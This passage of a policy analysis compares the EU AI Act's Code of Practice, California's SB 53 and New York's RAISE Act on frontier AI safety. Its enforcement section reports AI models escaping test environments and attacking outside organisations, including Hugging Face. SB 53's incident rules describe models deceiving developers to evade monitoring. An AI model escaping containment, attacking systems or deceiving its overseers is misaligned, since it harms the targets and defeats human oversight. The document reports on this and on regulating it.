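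After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days, which helps researchers whose results would embarrass the company.

The Code does not require a third-party audit. The evaluators examine only the model, whereas SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to check each year whether the company had followed its own framework. The Code mentions external auditors as one possible source of assurance and lets each company decide whether to use them.

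### Reporting incidents

METR's nine common elements of company frameworks do not include reporting accidents to a government. This duty came from the Act, and the Code sets the deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
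| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report that analyzes the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Only the last group of incidents gets the 15-day deadline that Anthropic had asked California for. The deadline for incidents that disrupt infrastructure is shorter than the 72 hours in SB 1047.

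### Who shaped the text

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the researcher Matthias Samwald chaired the work on the Safety and Security chapter, with six vice-chairs. More than 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society contributed comments or took part in workshops.

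As far as the documents show, the drafters drew more on shared norms than on any one company's policy. Prović writes that the Code builds on an international consensus that includes the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima Process, and aims to give it legal weight. The chapter cites "international approaches" for its list of risks and recommends a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. In their closing statement, the chairs mention OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as developers whose models the rules would cover, but do not credit any of them with a provision. This fits Anthropic's claim that frameworks informed the law, but does not support the idea that Anthropic's own framework had a special role.

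The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, named six systemic risks that signatories should address, including the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. The final text requires companies to address four. It lists automated research as a capability that companies should consider and as a possible cause of losing control, and gives discrimination only as an example of an additional risk that a company might identify. This change brought the Code closer to the companies' own frameworks, which focused on catastrophes and mostly left out discrimination.

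The drafters also left performance indicators out of the final chapter, although the Act allows for them "as appropriate" and earlier plans for the Code included them. Indicators would have let the AI Office measure a company's performance against a figure. Instead, the Code relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues had found in many of the companies' own escape clauses. The Code does define the word, as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company can't interpret it however it likes.

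Protection for whistleblowers also shrank. Earlier drafts had their own provisions, Prović reports, while the final text refers to an existing EU directive that probably does not cover employees in the United States, where most of the signatories' safety staff are likely to work. The chapter still gives a non-retaliation policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. Because of the gap in protection, the chairs recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, which has since launched one.

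In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that AI developers had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. The chairs described the chapter as the product of repeated feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. Both accounts can be true. Developers knew most about how the rules would work in practice, which was a good reason to consult them closely but also gave them an opportunity to weaken the rules. Lobbying could explain the dropped provisions, but so could the limits on what the Act allowed a code to require.

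Some companies wanted a delay as well as changes to the text. AI Frontiers mentions a letter from 46 chief executives asking for a two-year pause in the obligations for general-purpose models, and the US government also objected to the Code. The companies did not get the pause. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

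### Who signed

The European Commission's current list has 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and IBM. An earlier version had 28. Eight companies are no longer listed, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, none of them well-known model developers, and one company, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The companies for which the Safety and Security chapter matters most are still on the list.

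xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This is an unusual choice for a company whose own framework lacked several of the elements METR looked for, and it suggests that xAI did not consider the safety rules the most costly part of the Code.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. This criticism has some merit, because Article 55 does not mention, for example, a company's plans for the next six months. But the Article's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is so broad that a regulator could ask for similar information without a code. Meta is still bound by the Act and, having refused to sign, faces the uncertainty about how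 to comply that the Code was meant to remove.

Of the twelve companies that METR found to have frameworks, seven have signed at least the safety chapter. The other five, Meta, Magic, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA, have not. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which had no published frameworks, have not signed it either. The Code has mostly raised requirements for companies that already had some commitment to safety. The others still have duties under the Act itself, but the effect of those duties depends on enforcement.

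### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers came into force as planned on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, and higher pay to compete with Britain's AI Security Institute for experts.

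A test case had already appeared in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

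On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission was asking some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored the use of released models. The Commission did not contact every developer, because it was already in close discussion with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing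 to answer.

The Commission hardened its language on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

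By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient, according to Euronews reporting described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

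The same newsletter describes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups urged EU leaders to use all of these powers. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs to be able to verify. The Code is open to this criticism because its Model Reports contain a lot of information, but the company selects and interprets most of it. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are a first attempt to obtain information beyond what companies put in such documents.

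Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both attacks happened during testing. AI Frontiers had warned in July 2025 that models used only inside a company were a crucial gap, because a loss of control might begin there. The Code commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so it probably can't extend the law to activities the Act leaves out. The Commission's best argument may be that a developer that fails to contain a model during testing has also failed to assess its risks properly.

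On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or restricted a model under these rules.

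## California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It relies mainly on publication, whereas most of what developers disclose under the EU Code goes privately to a regulator. State senator Scott Wiener based the bill on a report by experts Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

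The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that its main idea, publishing safety frameworks, was an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. Lawmakers added that some developers' reporting was not consistent or full enough to protect the public, so reporting had to become compulsory.

### Who the law covers

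SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. SB 1047 used the same threshold but also set a minimum training cost, which SB 53 replaces with a test of the developer's revenue. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has all of the law's duties.

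When Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, counted five companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. All five had already published safety frameworks. If that count was right, the law's first effect was to keep those companies from abandoning the practice, and it would extend to others only once they grew large enough to be covered.

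SB 53 does not require a framework from a developer with modest revenue, even if its model is very capable. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might call for another law. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

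The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack therefore seems to count only if the model largely runs it alone, so an equally damaging attack in which a criminal gang closely directed the model could fall outside the definition.

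### A framework that the company writes and must follow

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Five match common elements that METR found in the voluntary frameworks: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, security for model weights, internal governance, and updates. The company must also explain how it uses outside assessors, considers national and international standards, responds to safety incidents, and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Finally, the framework must cover the risk from that internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

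The law requires a company to describe its approach to each subject but leaves much of the substance to the company. A developer must explain how it approaches the use of outside assessors, for example, but the law does not require it to hire any. It also sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing any standard. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in July that developers would define their own protocols, make them public "and then they will have to follow them," according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

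Lawmakers left out the pause commitment. A company must explain how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but the law does not require it to withhold the model if its safeguards prove inadequate. If the company has promised in its framework to withhold such a model, it must do so for as long as the promise remains there.

A large developer can also remove a promise from its framework. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and explain the change a few weeks later, although its report on the model would have to summarize what it had done to follow the framework. Under the EU Code, a signatory must send a changed framework to the AI Office within five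 business days and keep it state of the art.

SB 53 is stricter about false statements. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, and large frontier developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules directly address Amodei's 2024 complaint to Newsom that nothing prevented companies from misleading the public about their test results.

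Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The San Francisco Public Press points out that state officials have no right to inspect the redacted passages. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General unredacted plans.

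### Reports on models and on internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A smaller frontier developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework.

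Developers were already publishing much of this in system cards, and the law allows them to put the required information there. The Assembly committee had noted that these cards varied widely in depth, which could make some models look safer than others. SB 53 sets a minimum, but a summary can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a chapter, so the cards will probably still vary.

The most serious risks may arise before release, while only the company's own staff and systems are using a model. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

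### Safety incidents

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can submit reports too, although the office does not have to review them. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify companies.

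The law recognizes only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

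Only the last of these can occur before anyone has been harmed. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls it a world first. The statement gives the example of a developer that finds, during routine testing, that a model is lying about how well the controls against building a bioweapon are working. The developer must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

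The clause on stolen weights is much weaker. If a foreign government copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody had been hurt. A report would be of little use by then, because the thieves can train the safeguards away. The EU Code would give the developer five days to report the theft itself.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

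An employee who sues over being punished for reporting a concern has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not reported the concern. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised the concern every month, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

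SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger before it causes harm. They can also report a misleading statement or a breach of the developer's framework that has endangered nobody. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* argues that employees are mostly protected only after someone has been hurt, but the statute does not support this. Its definition of a critical safety incident does emphasize actual harm, but that definition is used to determine which jobs qualify an employee for protection.

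The outlet's other criticisms are sound. A danger that could kill 20 people would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, and most of a developer's employees have no safety role. Employees outside those roles can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it covers reports of lawbreaking, and a company can take a grave risk without breaking the law. Contractors have no protection under SB 53, although developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

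### Enforcement

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The penalty applies if the company fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited statement. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause does not specify a fine for them.

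A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and far less for the five companies in the newspaper's count. A fine this small is unlikely to deter a company by itself, and most of the deterrent is probably the publicity of a state lawsuit.

SB 53's fines, which go up to $1 million, punish breaches of the law's duties rather than the harm a catastrophe causes. The San Francisco Public Press therefore misread the penalty when it divided the maximum fine by 50 deaths and got $20,000 a life. Wiener had dropped SB 1047's liability rules, but SB 53 leaves existing rights to sue unchanged. *SB 53 might actually pass*, in the newsletter Transformer, suggested that the published frameworks could help people who sue by showing judges and juries what the industry regards as reasonable care. SB 53 might therefore indirectly have some of the same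 effect as SB 1047, which would have told courts to compare companies' protocols.

### Which duties companies had already accepted

Wiener's office said the bill would create a "level playing field" by codifying voluntary commitments made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That description is accurate for the duties to publish but much less accurate for the duties to report to the state.

| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier company practice | What the law added |
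|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All five companies in the newspaper's count had one | A company cannot withdraw it |
| Follow the framework | Companies policed themselves | The Attorney General can seek a fine |
| Explain changes to it | Promised at Seoul in 2024 | A 30-day deadline |
| Publish a report with each new model | System cards and model cards | Minimum contents |
| Run an anonymous channel for concerns | In Anthropic's policy since 2023 | Monthly updates and reports to directors |
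| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Not a common element of the frameworks | A new duty |
| Report safety incidents to the state | Not a common element of the frameworks | A new duty |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Not a common element of the frameworks | Rights that employees can enforce in court |

The last three duties in the table came mainly from the expert report, which recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protections and warned that advanced models might deceive their overseers inside a company.

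For a few provisions, the record also shows which companies lawmakers were looking at. The July bill would have required developers to describe their tests and safeguards, but it did not mention thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited two model reports that the experts had quoted in its analysis for the 16 July hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its o3 and o4-mini models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Both companies had measured their models against their own thresholds. The committee concluded that thresholds were "ubiquitous" in the industry and that outsiders could use them to check a developer's claims. Wiener agreed to add them to the bill.

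Thresholds had been central to Anthropic's policy since 2023, but the committee's evidence for them came from Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's traceable contribution was the $100 million figure in a revenue test that the committee added. The committee credited the figure to a transparency proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Two months later, lawmakers raised it to $500 million.

### How the bill changed in 2025

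SB 53 began as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. CalCompute remains in the law but depends on future funding. Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports in early July. The bill was strongest after the Assembly privacy committee amended it on 16 July. Two later rounds of changes, on 29 August and 5 September, weakened it.

| Provision | After the July hearing | Final law |
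|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million for repeated violations that knowingly endangered life | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, officers, and contractors or advisers who worked on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
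| Stolen or altered weights | Report every case | Report only cases that cause death or injury |
| A model first reaches one of the company's danger thresholds | Report to the state | No report |
| Risk from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to who is covered | The Attorney General could make them | The Department of Technology can recommend them |

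The biggest loss was the annual independent audit of whether a developer had substantially followed its framework. The auditor would also have had to identify any part too unclear to judge, which would have put pressure on companies to replace the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. The committee had compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams.

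Lawmakers deleted the requirement at the end of August. In *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Transformer wrote that catching a company that broke its framework would now depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. A week later, lawmakers reduced the number of insiders covered by the bill's whistleblower protections.

It is hard to establish who asked for each cut. The September analysis attributes the cuts as a group to "opposition concerns", without naming an opponent for each. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group. Wiener's staff declined to answer the newspaper's questions about individual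 edits.

The letters to the committee fill some of the gaps. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which included TechNet, asked lawmakers to do the following:

- exclude contractors from the definition of an employee
- accept existing model cards in place of a new kind of report, with only a high-level summary of tests
- stop requiring frameworks to describe safety measures "in specific detail"
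- deny the Attorney General the power to redefine who was covered
- leave out publicly available information and harm to which a model had not materially contributed

The final law does all of these, so this coalition got much of what it asked for while still opposing the bill. The letter does not prove that the coalition influenced the law, and others may have made the same requests in private.

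Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the whistleblower protections, citing leaked trade secrets and damaging publicity. Gandhi partly agreed, because he thought protecting too many people would invite unfair use of the law. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed the earlier draft and called the narrower version concerning.

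Anthropic asked unsuccessfully in 2024 for SB 1047 to give developers 15 days to report an incident and to exclude contractors from whistleblower protection. SB 53 does both. Wiener's July draft already had the 15-day deadline, and no public document shows that Anthropic asked again to exclude contractors.

No company or trade group has publicly taken responsibility for removing the audit requirement, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million or narrowing the requirement to report stolen weights. The first two changes could just as easily have come from the governor's office as from industry, since Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and this one also needed his signature.

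### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last big round of amendments. It was the only one of the five companies to support the bill publicly. It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalize what it and others, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, were already doing.

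Anthropic's main argument for the law in 2025 was that, without it, competition might increasingly push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that spends months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and if disclosure is optional, the second company can hide the difference. Anthropic had been more hopeful in 2023, when it expected competition itself to raise standards in a "race to the top".

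The argument works better for disclosure than for safety. Under SB 53 a rival cannot stop publishing its framework or its risk assessments, but it can weaken its safeguards if it changes the framework and gives a reason. Customers and critics would then know about the change, and Anthropic was relying on that to deter the company. A year earlier Anthropic had doubted that publicity alone was enough and had wanted liability as well, but it endorsed SB 53 even though the law adds no liability.

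Anthropic suggested three future improvements. It was concerned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. Until a few days earlier, the bill had required more detailed disclosures and given the Attorney General the power to make rules. Anthropic did not ask lawmakers to restore the audits.

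The law required little new work from Anthropic, which already had most of the required documents, and it imposed the same requirements on rivals. This is a reason to discount Anthropic's enthusiasm a little, but it doesn't make the company's argument wrong. OpenAI and Google also had frameworks and system cards, so compliance would have been fairly easy for them too, but neither supported the law.

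### OpenAI, Google and Meta

In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already committed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, does not mention SB 53 by name.

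Lehane gave three main reasons. He said duplicate and inconsistent rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored state law. Federal agencies, he argued, could do testing that a state could not, because they had access to sensitive information and national security expertise. He also said California would have more influence if it reinforced standards that leading democracies already shared. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law often blamed for delaying construction.

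The point about expertise is a good one, since California has nothing like the federal centre's access to classified information. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information and does not require the state to test models, so a federal testing agreement would not have replaced it. Wiener's office noted that companies disclose their safety plans privately under the EU rules but must publish them under SB 53, though in less detail. As Lehane worded it, OpenAI's proposal would have removed this duty to publish for any company that signed the Code, even if the company did not then follow it.

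The final law includes a much narrower form of deemed compliance, which applies only to incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's own requirements. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule, but if it breaks that rule, it also violates California's law. The EU Code does not qualify. Lawmakers added the clause after the July hearing, so OpenAI's letter may have influenced it, but OpenAI did not get the exemption it had asked for. The company changed its position on state law in 2026.

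The San Francisco Public Press reported that Google took no public position on the bill. Meta set up a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, to resist AI regulation. Neither company sent the committee a formal objection, and trade groups did most of the public arguing.

### The objections

SB 53 drew much less opposition than SB 1047 had in 2024. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations had registered against SB 1047. The Assembly committee's September list for SB 53 shows nine opponents, all trade or business groups. Five opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while the California Chamber of Commerce and three others opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Transformer reported that the industry now made its case mostly in Wiener's office, complaining of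 needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

The coalition's best argument was that the bill should have regulated models by risk instead of companies by size. It pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with influential models, and quoted the governor's experts, who had advised against thresholds based on developer size. SB 53 does depart from that advice. Wiener's side could answer that the revenue test protected startups, as opponents of SB 1047 had demanded, and that smaller frontier developers still had to report incidents. But neither point addresses dangerous models trained below the computing threshold, a gap the legislature conceded in its findings.

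The coalition also feared that disclosure would help attackers. It compared publishing an account of a company's security to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. The objection was strong in July, when the bill required "specific detail", but the final version requires only a description of the company's approach and allows redactions. The Chamber of Progress had warned in July that even explaining a redaction could expose a company's strategies or weaknesses, but under the law a company must explain a redaction only as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose.

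Third, the coalition wanted the law to state that a developer is not responsible for a version of its model that someone else has substantially changed, because a developer that has released a model's weights cannot control or even observe what others do with them. Lawmakers did not add this. The omission matters most for developers of downloadable models such as Meta's Llama, because the law leaves unclear when an incident involving a modified copy still "pertains" to the original.

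The coalition called $1 million excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. In July the committee had partly met these concerns by limiting the penalty for harmless accidental violations to $10,000 and allowing 30 days to fix a first one. Lawmakers removed both provisions when they cut the maximum penalty, so the final law has lower penalties for the worst offences but could impose higher ones for the smallest. A court should still set a low penalty for a late document, because the amount must depend on severity. The coalition also worried that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the first report can be very short and the developer can amend it later.

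The disagreement about innovation was more basic. The Chamber of Progress argued that planning for speculative misuse would divert money from demonstrable harms, and that companies might leave California. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked Wiener how he knew the bill would not stifle innovation. He replied that a serious accident would provoke a much harsher reaction than this "very light touch" bill. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, defended the focus on transparency as "evidence-generating policy", a way to learn which risks are real before regulating them more closely. This answers the charge of speculation fairly well, but it depends on companies reporting the evidence, and the September amendments had narrowed the range of incidents they must report.

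Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House, doubted that mandatory disclosures would do much to increase the average American's trust in AI companies. He told Transformer that the bill could still be worthwhile.

### Passage

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

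In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Governor Newsom's office said the law filled a gap left by the federal government and offered the country a model. The three leaders of the expert group added, more cautiously, that the law "moves us towards" their principle of "trust but verify". Their report had recommended independent assessment and whistleblower protection for contractors as well as employees, but the final law does not require independent assessment or extend whistleblower protection to contractors.

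## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's lawmakers passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter in several ways. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and it allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after lawmakers agreed to replace most of its text with SB 53's. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

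### The bill that passed in June

Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member with a master's degree in machine learning, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) traces the bill's inspiration to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed. Bores wrote that developers needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and refrain from firing employees who flag risks. He wanted to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all".

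In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores says he acted because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House. He said they were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety cards. He wanted minimum legal requirements that would still apply when a company had profit targets to meet or money to raise.

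Only two of his four demands, the safety plan and the incident reports, were still in the bill when the legislature voted. Accounts conflict on what happened to the audits. The original bill required an outside audit every year, with a report to the state's Attorney General. According to the memo *AI Audits*, the first amended version, A6453-A, kept the audit, along with a review of the company's internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The full text of the second amended version, A6453-B, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) has no audit requirement.

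The legislature removed the audits before it voted on the bill and before Hochul had proposed any changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* wrongly names A6453-A as the bill that passed, which would mean that the audits survived until Hochul's rewrite, but the 2026 amendment expressly replaces A6453-B. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributes the audits' removal to concerns about their cost and effectiveness. Bores's office dropped the whistleblower protections because it believed New York's labor law already covered most of the same conduct.

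The June text also omits two earlier rules on liability. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* describes an early version that banned contracts waiving a developer's liability and let courts disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to escape responsibility.

The safety plan requirements were still stricter than SB 53's. A developer had to describe protections that, if they worked, "would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", so the Attorney General could have argued that a plan was inadequate even if the developer had followed it perfectly. The Attorney General could also demand a nearly unredacted copy of the plan. The developer had to keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

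In other respects, the June bill was weaker than SB 53. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while SB 53 counts risks to more than 50 people. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a forum post, cited this difference in arguing that the New York bill was not strictly better for safety. The bill also did not require a public report on each new model or regular summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models.

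### A ban on releasing unsafe models

The bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047 had a similar rule. Of the American bills, these two came closest to a legal commitment to pause.

The ban was narrower than Anthropic's original promise, because it did not require a company to stop training. But developers could not have removed it themselves. Anthropic deleted its promise in February 2026, and the ban, had it survived, would still have applied to the company's releases.

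The text does not make the ban depend on the developer's own finding that the risk is unreasonable, though MultiState and Transformer both describe it that way. The Attorney General could have disputed a company's judgment and asked a court for a fine or an order to stop the violation. Much of the evidence would still have come from the company's own tests, so the duty to keep records detailed enough to repeat those tests mattered.

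The ban would also have covered some uses inside a company, because the June bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. In the final law, "deploy" covers only making a model available to others.

Critics objected to the word "unreasonable". Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that the word gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society agreed that much would depend on how the Attorney General read it, although Transformer noted that many laws have this problem. The objection has more force for AI than for most products, because there is no agreed method for deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A developer might have released a model in good faith and learned only in court that its judgment was wrong.

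The bill limited this danger. Harm that someone else did with the model counted only if the developer had been a substantial factor in causing it, could reasonably have foreseen it and could have prevented it.

Without the ban, a developer whose own tests reveal a serious danger can still release the model. As under SB 53, it must withhold the model only if its own framework includes a promise to do so, and only until it removes that promise.

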